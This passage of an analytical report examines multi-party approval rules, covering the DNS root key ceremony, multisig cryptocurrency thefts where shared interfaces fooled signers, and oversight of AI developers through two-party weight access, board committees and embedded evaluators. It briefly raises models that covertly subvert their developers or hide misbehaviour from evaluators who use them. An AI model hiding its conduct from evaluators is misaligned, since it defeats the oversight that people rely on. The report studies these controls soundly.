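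The delay did no damage, because each ceremony produces signatures for the following three months and ICANN had time to spare. But the faulty lock would have stopped the ceremony even if every officer had been present and willing. When engineers calculate how often a 3-of-7 rule will block an action, they should include failures of equipment that all seven people depend on, such as a lock.

The pandemic caused a different problem two months later. Spreading the officers across the world makes it harder for one government to coerce three of them, but most of them then have to fly to the ceremony. Staff considered gathering only the officers who lived in the United States, or holding the ceremony with no officers present. *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (Davies, 2020) reports that staff eventually arranged for four officers to send their credentials to four surrogates near Los Angeles. The ceremony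 produced nine months of signatures instead of three because nobody knew when the next one could take place.

When ICANN first suggested using the cards without their holders, Myasoedov (2020) objected that it would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. His objection was reasonable, although ICANN had always been able to do without the holders because the cards and the modules are in its own buildings. In slides presented that June, IANA (2020) acknowledged that the facilities can operate in a disaster without the minimum number of holders, that nobody had clearly defined what would justify doing so, and that staff had previously drilled open the boxes of two holders who had resigned. The 3-of-7 rule is thus a strong check on an outsider or a lone employee, but ICANN's management can bypass it by drilling open the boxes. The main restraint on management is publicity. ICANN streams the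 ceremonies live and publishes the script beforehand, and auditors attend, so using the key secretly would also require hiding a break-in.

The root key also shows why refreshing shares is attractive. Replacing the key itself means updating signature-checking software around the world, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. ICANN generated the current key in 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Four days later, it announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN intends to revoke the old key in January 2027, about two and a half years after it generated the new one.

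### Different holders, same hardware

In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published a flaw called ROCA. A software library from the German chipmaker Infineon chose the prime numbers behind RSA keys, a widely used type, from too small a set. Anyone with the public half of a key could recognize the pattern and work out the secret half. For a common key length, the researchers estimated that this would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time. The library had been used for about five years in smart cards, security tokens and laptops, and products containing it had passed official security certification. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

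If five keyholders on five continents had each approved requests with an RSA key generated on one of these chips, an attacker could have calculated three of their keys for around $100,000 without approaching any of them, even if the holders were honest, well guarded and strangers to one another. Secret sharing would not necessarily have avoided the problem. If a dealer had encrypted each share with the public key from the holder's card before sending it, an eavesdropper who recorded the messages could have decrypted enough of them to rebuild the secret.

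How much it helps to buy from several vendors depends on how the system uses the hardware. Copying a whole key onto two makes of device protects the owner if one make stops working, but it also lets a thief steal the key through a flaw in either make. A 2-of-3 scheme with one share on each of three makes protects against both problems, because a flaw in one make exposes only one share and the failure of one make leaves the two shares needed to use the key. A flaw in a component common to several makes could still expose enough shares to steal the key, and Infineon's library was in many companies' products.

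The root key does not have this protection. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that ICANN had to abandon a key it generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the modules. ICANN then switched vendors and generated another key. Under IANA's policy, staff copy each key between devices of the same make, so every copy of the new key depends on one vendor's design.

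### Honest holders and a wrong request

A threshold scheme does not check whether a request is sensible or disastrous. FROST takes the message as a string of bytes and produces a signature if enough holders take part. If malware on a shared system shows every holder a harmless request while submitting a different one, they may all unknowingly sign the wrong request. Thieves have emptied some shared cryptocurrency wallets this way. Such an attack does not contradict the scheme's security proof, because no signature is forged.

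Holders therefore need a separate way to check what they are signing. At the root key ceremony, Verisign supplies the keys to be signed, and the policy requires their origin to be confirmed either by a cryptographic link to the previous set or by a recognized Verisign representative through another channel. Approving the release of an AI model would be harder, because confirming that the file came from the developer would not show that the model was safe to release.

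### Who appoints the holders

A threshold scheme requires a set number of shares, regardless of who holds them. Shamir proposed giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so that with a threshold of three the president could sign alone. He meant this as a useful feature, but the same thing happens unintentionally when three of five holders work for one ministry or owe their positions to one person. An outsider looking at the signatures would still see a valid 3-of-5 scheme.

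IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes how ICANN chooses the root key's holders. Candidates volunteer, pass background checks and serve without pay, apart from help with travel. IANA selects among them for variety in geography, culture and experience, discusses them privately, and may dismiss a holder who attends no ceremony in a year. The body that the holders are supposed to check therefore selects them, much as an American president appoints the officials who would certify a launch order under Betts and Waxman's proposal. The root key's holders are better placed to refuse than those officials, because they have other careers and little to lose. IANA also limits retirements for long service to one holder per regular ceremony and publishes every holder's name. Filling three of a facility's seven seats with compliant people through such retirements would therefore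 take at least three ceremonies and leave a public record.

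## Shared keys for digital money

Digital money provides much better evidence of how a k-of-n rule fares against determined thieves than the internet's root key, which nobody is known to have attacked. A signature from the right key can usually move the money, and no bank can reverse the payment, so companies protect large sums with thousands of k-of-n arrangements. Thieves attack these constantly. The security firm Blockaid counted 212 incidents and $1.1 billion in losses in the first half of 2026 (CryptoPotato, *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*, 2026). Nearly four in five attacks exploited flaws in code, but misuse of privileged keys caused about $790 million of the losses. North Korean hackers alone took a record $2 billion in 2025 (Gerut, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, 2026).

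These failures are also unusually public, because anyone can read a blockchain, the shared ledger that records transfers of digital money. Outsiders can see when a wallet was emptied and often how many signatures it took. By contrast, a company whose model weights have been copied still has the original and may never notice the theft.

### From proposal to transfer

Multi-signature custody of digital assets requires signatures from several keys for each transfer. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a multi-signature wallet is usually a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. The contract holds the money, a list of the owners' addresses and the threshold k.

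To make a transfer, one owner proposes a transaction that specifies the recipient, the amount and any further instructions. The wallet software condenses it into a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single digit. Each owner reviews the proposal on a screen and signs the hash with a private key, which is often stored on a small separate device. Someone then submits the signatures to the contract, which checks that at least k of them are valid, match the transaction and come from different owners. If so, the contract carries out the transaction and advances a counter so that nobody can reuse the signatures.

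The owners can't tell what a hash stands for by reading it, so they depend on software to show them. They need to look closely, because a transaction can either pay someone or replace the program that governs the wallet. If it replaces the program, whoever wrote the new one controls everything in the wallet.

Multi-signature owners each create a whole key, so unlike the holders of a threshold key, they need no dealer. The contract also makes public the signing rule and the addresses that signed each transfer, which a threshold signature hides. However, threshold signatures work on blockchains that have no multi-signature feature, cost less in fees, and let the holders change without a public transaction. They also don't rely on a wallet contract, which can itself be a common cause of failure. In 2017, one faulty contract froze hundreds of Parity wallets.

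### The main thefts

| Theft | Rule | Loss | What the signers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, a bridge between blockchains, March 2022 | 5-of-9 | $540–625 million | One company that could use five of the keys |
| Harmony, another bridge, June 2022 | 2-of-5 | $100 million | One company's servers |
| WazirX, an Indian exchange, July 2024 | 4-of-6, including an outside custodian | $235 million | The custodian's interface, according to WazirX |
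| Radiant, a lending service, October 2024 | 3-of-11 | $50 million | Malware that hid the real transactions |
| Bybit, an exchange, February 2025 | Three signatures | $1.5 billion | One supplier's interface |
| Liquid, a bitcoin network run by a federation, 2026 | 11-of-15 | $320 million | Probably a bug in software that they all ran |
| Binance, the largest exchange, October 2026 | Automatic signing | $6.3 billion | One signing service for many keys |

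None of these thieves is known to have broken the cryptography or reached the threshold by stealing keys one at a time from unrelated organizations.

### How many parties held Ronin's nine keys

Ronin carried money between Ethereum and the blockchain of an online game, Axie Infinity. Nine computers, called validators, each held a key, and Fortune (2022) reported that five of them had to sign any withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, thieves used five keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Ronin discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not make a withdrawal (Ronin, *Community Alert*, 2022). Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026) puts the loss at $540 million and PhantomLayer's *The Ronin Bridge and the Limits of Distributed Keys* at $625 million, probably because the price of ether rose between the theft and its discovery.

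Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators. Axie DAO, an organization of the game's users, ran a fifth. In November 2021, heavy traffic led Axie DAO to let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. That arrangement ended in December, but Axie DAO's validator still accepted requests from Sky Mavis, according to a Ronin Q&A that ChainCatcher reproduced. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore obtain five signatures, the number required.

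If four separate organizations ran the other four validators, the nine keys nominally belonged to six parties. The protection depended on how many of those parties a thief had to compromise. The table uses an assumed 1% chance that each party fails in a year, independently of the others.

| How the keys were held | Fewest parties whose failure allows a theft | Yearly chance of a wrongful authorization |
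|---|---|---|
| Nine parties with one key each | 5 | 1 in 80 million |
| Sky Mavis with four keys, five others with one each | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Sky Mavis able to use five keys, four others with one each | 1 | 1 in 100 |

In the second row, a theft requires both Sky Mavis and at least one of the five others to fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × (1 − 0.99⁵), or about 0.0005. The leftover permission made theft about twenty times more likely without changing the published rule.

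For wrongful authorizations, then, the nine keys amounted to one party, because Sky Mavis could approve a withdrawal without the other four keyholders, and those four together could neither approve one nor block one. A standard measure of concentration would overstate the number of parties. Economists square each firm's share of a market, add the squares and divide one by the total. With one share of five-ninths and four of one-ninth, this gives 81/29, or about 2.8 equal parties. A count of keyholders should therefore begin with the smallest group that can reach the threshold.

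After the theft, Sky Mavis said it would require approval from eight of the nine validators. With the old permission gone, a thief would have to compromise Sky Mavis and four of the five other parties. The higher threshold would also block more legitimate withdrawals. If each party is unavailable 5% of the time, the share blocked rises from about 1% to 7%, mostly because Sky Mavis's absence alone would be enough to block a withdrawal.

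Three months after the Ronin theft, thieves took about $100 million from Harmony's bridge. That bridge was weaker from the start, because two of its five keys were enough to move the money. Harmony's own servers held the keys that the thieves used.

### Several signers and one screen

The wallet that WazirX lost in 2024 had a better division of keys. WazirX held five of them and Liminal, a separate custody company, held the sixth. A transfer needed approval from three of WazirX's signers and then from Liminal, so Liminal could veto any transfer. WazirX said Liminal's interface had shown its signers something other than what they were signing. Liminal denied that its systems were at fault and pointed to WazirX's computers. Whichever company was right, Liminal also approved a transaction it should have refused.

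Radiant's rule had a different weakness. It let any three of eleven keyholders approve a transaction, and each additional keyholder gave a thief another target. If each keyholder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, a 3-of-11 rule is about sixteen times as likely to fail as a 3-of-5 rule. The three people whose signatures the thieves used worked on separate computers and kept their keys on separate devices, but the same malware had infected all three computers. It displayed harmless transactions while sending different ones to the devices for signing.

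The theft from Bybit was much larger and followed a similar pattern. Three people, including the chief executive, approved what looked like a routine transfer from a wallet the exchange kept offline for safety. All three used the same supplier's web interface, which someone had altered. Finance.ua's *Самые громкие криптовзломы последних лет (инфографика)* describes a system that displayed transfers as legitimate while sending the money to the thieves. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week, according to Reuters' *FBI Says North Korea Was Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

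More signers would have made little difference at Bybit, because each would have seen the same false screen. Their offline devices displayed the transaction separately, but as technical data that few people could interpret. A supplier can cause all the signers to fail together, even when its customers choose them carefully. The Record reports that American and Japanese officials traced the 2024 theft of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM to a compromised maker of wallet software. The thieves probably used their access to alter a genuine request from a DMM employee.

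Flaws in the devices that store keys can also cause shared failures, as the Infineon flaw did. A 2021 software update to the Coldcard, a device for keeping bitcoin keys offline, weakened the randomness it used to create new keys, and thieves exploited the flaw in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The known victims mostly held their bitcoin under single keys, but a 3-of-5 wallet with three keys created on affected Coldcards would also have been exposed.

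### The largest cases of 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in what was probably the largest theft ever. They emptied hot wallets, which an exchange keeps online to pay withdrawals immediately. No group of people approves each payment. A signing service checks the request against the company's policies and then signs it, so anyone who controls the service can send money without having the key, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains. Binance's preliminary findings, reported in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), point to unauthorized access to this service. Binance said it had no evidence that any private key had leaked.

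The wallets had different types of keys and signing methods. According to Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026), the analytics firm TRM Labs found that wallets on nine networks all produced valid signatures for the thieves within about half an hour. The different keys were not independent safeguards because one service could use them all. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, wrote that the exchange Bitget had lost $387 million "the same way" in September.

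Binance was able to limit the damage because some digital currencies have issuers who can freeze them. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) reported that about $2.7 billion was frozen. An AI company would not have this option, because nobody could freeze a stolen copy of a model's weights.

The theft from Liquid suggests that choosing independent keyholders may not be enough. Liquid lets exchanges settle bitcoin payments quickly by issuing tokens against locked bitcoin. Its federation has more than 80 member companies, a far wider spread of owners than Ronin had, and its published design requires 11 of 15 of them to sign before any bitcoin leaves. Yet about 4,000 of the 4,200 bitcoin in the federation's wallet left it in a single episode, according to The Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (2026),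 whose headline gives the loss in Singapore dollars. Liquid said that the key was not compromised.

The security executive Aneirin Flynn said preliminary evidence pointed to a bug that let someone create tokens with no bitcoin behind them. If so, the federation's computers applied the same faulty rules to the counterfeit tokens and paid out as designed. The people who took the bitcoin reportedly described themselves as benevolent hackers who planned to return it, but the signers had still authorized withdrawals that they should have stopped.

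KelpDAO, a financial service, lost $292 million in April after its checks accepted a false record. According to Finance.ua, an attack on an outside system that verified transactions between blockchains led KelpDAO to release real assets against collateral that did not exist. Blockaid linked this theft, and the theft of $285 million from the exchange Drift the same month, to the North Korean group that the FBI blames for the Bybit and Binance thefts.

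### L2BEAT's standard for security councils

Most owners of multi-signature wallets decide for themselves how independent their keyholders should be. An exception is the rollup, a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum and records the results there. Many rollups have a security council, a group of people who can change the network's software in an emergency and could therefore take the users' money. The research group L2BEAT rates rollups, and before it gives one a middle rating, called Stage 1, it expects the council to meet four conditions:

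- It has at least eight members.
- At least 75% of them must consent to an action.
- Enough members come from outside the company running the rollup to block an action by themselves.
- The public knows who the members are.

Under a 9-of-12 rule, four refusals block an action, so at least four members must be outsiders. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes five councils.

| Council | Rule | Who chose the members | Who else must consent |
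|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9-of-12 | Token holders, by election | Nobody, for emergency upgrades |
| Optimism | 10-of-13 | Token holders' delegates, by election | The Optimism Foundation |
| Celo | 6-of-8 | No election | The developer, cLabs |
| Taiko | 7-of-9 for emergencies, 5-of-9 for standard upgrades | Taiko's team | Token holders can veto standard upgrades |
| Scroll, now dissolved | 9-of-12 | Scroll | Scroll's team, which carried out standard upgrades when it saw fit |

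All five councils meet the conditions on size and, for emergencies, on the threshold. They differ more in how independent their members are. Taiko's council includes the company's employees, so it meets the third condition only if outsiders hold at least three of its nine seats. Scroll chose independent and technically skilled members but did not publish which member controlled which key, so the public could not tell who had signed. Scroll's team eventually dissolved the council without a vote of token holders.

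The condition about outsiders is weaker than it looks. A company could meet it while holding eight seats on a 9-of-12 council, and would then need to persuade, bribe or deceive only one of the four outsiders. Ronin would have met it before Sky Mavis received its extra permission, because five of the nine keys were outside Sky Mavis, exactly enough to block a withdrawal. The 75% threshold would have stopped the theft, because it would have required seven signatures and the thieves had five.

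None of the four conditions covers the software that members use, which was the common cause at Bybit and Radiant. L2BEAT reports that almost all of Arbitrum's members check proposals with their own tools, and that it is arguably infeasible to get them to sign a malicious proposal blindly. Scroll's team gave its council tools and step-by-step guides, so more members checked proposals. They often found mistakes, including a wrongly assigned permission that the team had to correct. But a dishonest team could have used those tools to deceive every member at once. L2BEAT thinks the tools were still worth having, partly because members can inspect a tool's code faster than they can write their own tool. A council could reduce the risk by asking a few members to use separate tools each time.

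*Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a post on the network's forum, notes that identity checks can confirm council members' names but cannot show whether a member is acting as a proxy for someone else. Elections give Arbitrum's token holders some control over this risk, and L2BEAT observes that the network's operator cannot count on any member's signature. However, many people who can vote on a rollup's affairs also have money in it, so even elected members may share an interest in approving changes that raise the token's price.

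Careful checking takes time, and actions by Arbitrum's council take at least 24 hours on average, which may be too slow when a thief is emptying the network. In *Security Council*, a discussion on Optimism's forum, one participant suggested that a 6-of-8 council would have less trouble gathering signatures across time zones than a 9-of-12 council, which has the same 75% threshold. Which council does better depends on the deadline. If each member has a 50% chance of being asleep or busy in the first hour, the smaller council fails to gather enough signatures 86% of the time and the larger one 93%. If members have several days and each has only a 5% chance of being unreachable, the smaller council fails 0.6% of the time and the larger one 0.2%.

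### The attempts that failed

A theft from a blockchain soon becomes public, but a thief who steals too few keys to move the money usually leaves no public trace. Suppose that in one year 95 thieves each steal one key and get no further, while five others empty wallets by compromising an interface that all the signers use. The public record would contain only the five thefts, all with a common cause, even though the k-of-n rules had stopped 95% of the attacks.

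The list of thefts is therefore a poor guide to how often such rules fail, but it is better evidence of how they fail. Shared causes are common among the failures, as the beta factor model predicts. Even this evidence may be skewed, because a list of the largest thefts favours exchanges and bridges that hold huge sums in one place, and much of what outsiders know about the thefts comes from victims who had reason to blame a supplier.

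Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempted attacks in 2026 before one succeeded and cost $6.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The figure of 57 covers all of Binance's defences, so it doesn't show how many attempts a second signature stopped.

Security councils have the most encouraging record. L2BEAT reports that thieves often target the signers of multi-signature wallets with malware and deception but have not yet succeeded against a council. It attributes much of this to how councils choose their members. L2BEAT has first-hand experience of the work, so it is well informed but not entirely detached. The record is also short. If ten councils had each operated for three years without a theft, one could rule out with 95% confidence only a failure rate above about 10% per council per year.

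## Dividing approval between AI companies, auditors and government

An AI company's closest equivalent to a shared wallet is the store that holds its model weights. The keyholders are usually colleagues, often in the same office, and one of them may be the person trying to steal the weights. Decisions to train or release a model involve more senior people and, since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders. These outsiders can examine a great deal but cannot block a decision.

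### A colleague's consent

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control for every system that developers use to build, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under this rule, no employee has standing access to the critical systems. An engineer who needs access must ask a coworker for it and give a business reason, and the access is temporary. Anthropic was still introducing the rule itself at the time, but said that large technology companies already worked this way.

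In a typical case, an engineer has to repair a server that holds model weights. The engineer files a request stating which server they need to access, why, and for how long. If a colleague approves, the company's access system issues a temporary credential, records what the engineer does and cancels the credential when the time is up.

The time limit helps even if colleagues approve every request. Suppose an engineer needs the server for four hours a month. If she had standing access, a thief with her password could open the server at any time in the month's 730 hours. Temporary access would lock the thief out for more than 99% of that time. Requiring a colleague's consent also helps protect against a dishonest engineer, who would have to recruit or deceive the colleague.

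A requester may not find it hard to invent a convincing reason for approval. When a colleague gets a message at two in the morning saying that a training run has crashed, they know only what the requester wrote. A company can reduce the damage from a bad approval by limiting what an approved session allows. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, points out that most work with weights does not require reading the whole file freely, so engineers can work through interfaces that resist copying. With such an interface, the colleague can approve a repair without also approving a download.

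RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
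| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Level three is the first to cover threats from insiders. A company where one engineer can copy the weights alone can hardly claim to have reached it, so that level and every level above it should require a second approver. This rule becomes less sufficient at higher levels, because an intelligence service with $1 billion can recruit two employees or, probably more cheaply, break into the computer that records their approvals.

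When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the servers. Weights can take up terabytes, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. But shortly before the release, Anthropic had amended its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that the exclusion applied to employees with access to systems that process the weights, who are the people a second approver is meant to stop. A company can use a control without promising that it will defeat a determined employee, so outsiders should not read "two-party authorization" as a claim that the weights are safe from staff.

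Having more people who can give approval also raises the chance that two of them are traitors, as it does with guards at a nuclear site. The two would still have to find each other, although a foreign intelligence service that had recruited both could introduce them.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed also requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Blockport's *OpenAI releases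 Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists multi-party approval for sensitive actions among the security measures OpenAI recommends.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A recommendation against a release may be hard to ignore, especially if it is in writing. But the release does not need the group's consent, so the group is not a keyholder in this report's sense.

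The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, has more power. It can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to The Decoder, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that it can also require the company to reduce a risk. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* reported that the committee reviewed the assessment of o1, a model from 2024. Under OpenAI's restructuring agreements, the nonprofit foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company must consider only its mission when it decides on safety and security.

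Even so, this kind of oversight differs from a k-of-n rule, under which a keyholder who does not respond has not consented. If the committee does not respond, the decision of OpenAI's leadership apparently stands. The committee therefore has to notice a problem and act in time, and it relies largely on the company's own staff for information.

There is even some dispute over who those staff are. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The answer affects how much the committee can learn, but an outsider cannot easily settle the question.

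### What colleagues share

Approvers at one company share an employer who can dismiss them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly while collaborating with outsiders. The company may have been right that they broke its rules. But the dismissals will probably make every colleague who saw them more hesitant to tell an outsider about a problem.

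The approvers also use the same login system. The system verifies each approval by checking a credential, so an administrator who can reset passwords may be able to produce both approvals. An intruder who takes over the system that issues credentials doesn't need an engineer's help, much as the thieves at Binance didn't need a private key. A company can reduce this shared weakness by giving approvers separate hardware keys that no administrator can replace alone, but someone must still be able to help an employee who has lost a key.

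Commercial pressure is harder to remove by design. Employees who hold shares gain from a successful launch, and an engineer who delays one may disappoint colleagues. The largest test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees were expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute did not concern the release of a particular model, and many employees may have thought the board was wrong. But the board had clear legal power to overrule the chief executive, and it still could not make its decision last once staff and investors opposed it.

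Nobody has measured β, the share of failures that affect all keyholders at once, within a single company. It may be fairly low for stolen laptops and careless mistakes, in which case requiring a second engineer's approval is worthwhile. It is probably close to one when the chief executive decides to release a model too soon, because every internal approver answers to the chief executive. Requiring a third or fourth internal signature would do little to prevent such a release.

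### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
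- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not set standards for auditors' qualifications or independence, and companies do not have to publish the audit results. The National Law Review still considers it valuable because six leading companies have accepted that management should not be the only judge of its own controls, and because Congress could later turn the commitments into law.

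The accord does not require anyone outside the company to consent to a release, so its four layers are not a 4-of-4 rule. They combine separation of duties with an audit. The layers also depend on one another. The board committee reads the auditors' reports, and the auditors see only what the company shows them, so if the company withholds a document from them, the third and fourth layers may fail together.

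### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations a month later. The terms of these arrangements vary widely.

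| Evaluator | Host | Task or access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for covert subversion by models | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
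| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Publication rights matter most where an evaluator has no veto. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot block them, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides. Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines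 to attest, Apollo can say so. This gives readers some warning that evidence is missing, though it is much less useful than seeing the evidence.

Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams. thezvi considers the four partners credible and is glad the work is happening, but notes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, may come closer because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

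Money is another possible common cause. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture earns part of its income by helping clients deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. METR is better placed, with reported commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should let it survive losing any one company's goodwill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* disclosed that AI companies had given METR compute credits and non-public access in earlier years. METR still needs a developer's permission for such access.

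METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could lead it to miss the same danger at both companies. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR's team at Anthropic is walled off from its METR colleagues. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but limits how much colleagues elsewhere can correct the team.

Evaluators may also share tools with the developers they check. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much material to read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If evaluators use a developer's own model to search for that model's misbehaviour, it may hide from them anything it hides from the developer.

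Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Like the extra guards in Sagan's argument, an evaluator who can reach the weights but whose approval isn't required gives thieves another person to target without adding a barrier. Developers can limit this risk by letting evaluators run experiments on the company's machines but not copy the weights.

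Boero reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who also work on the premises of the firms they inspect. But American bank examiners work for public agencies with legal powers over the banks. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors often deferred to the banks they oversaw. A private evaluator has stronger reasons to defer, because the company chose it and can decline to invite it back.

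State law does not yet provide much independent oversight of AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to publish it, and officials can then check some of their claims. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they do not have to hire any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argues that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment.

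The same work illustrates how small the field is. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another writer to the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. A further contributor works at Transluce. None of this is improper, but an evaluator who may want a job at the developer next year is somewhat less independent than you would expect from someone at a separate organization.

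A state can at least act without a company's invitation. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI cannot choose the attorney general or decide what he may publish. But a lawsuit comes after the incidents it concerns, and a court has yet to test California's claims.

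### What changed when auditors stopped working for the plants

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much an auditor's independence can matter. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years, and reported the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

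The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the treatment group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Plants outside the treatment group kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, where one would expect an invented reading to fall. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

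These figures allow a rough comparison with the levels of dependence that nuclear engineers use. If every violation that the old auditors reported was real, they missed 52 of every 59 violating plants, or 88%. That is well above "high" dependence, at which a second person repeats about half of the first one's failures. An 80% reduction would lower that share to about 18%, close to "moderate" dependence. The 80% figure covers several pollutants, so it may not apply exactly to particulates, but the change would still be large.

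Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, which makes it less clear which of them produced the improvement. An institution that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller improvement.

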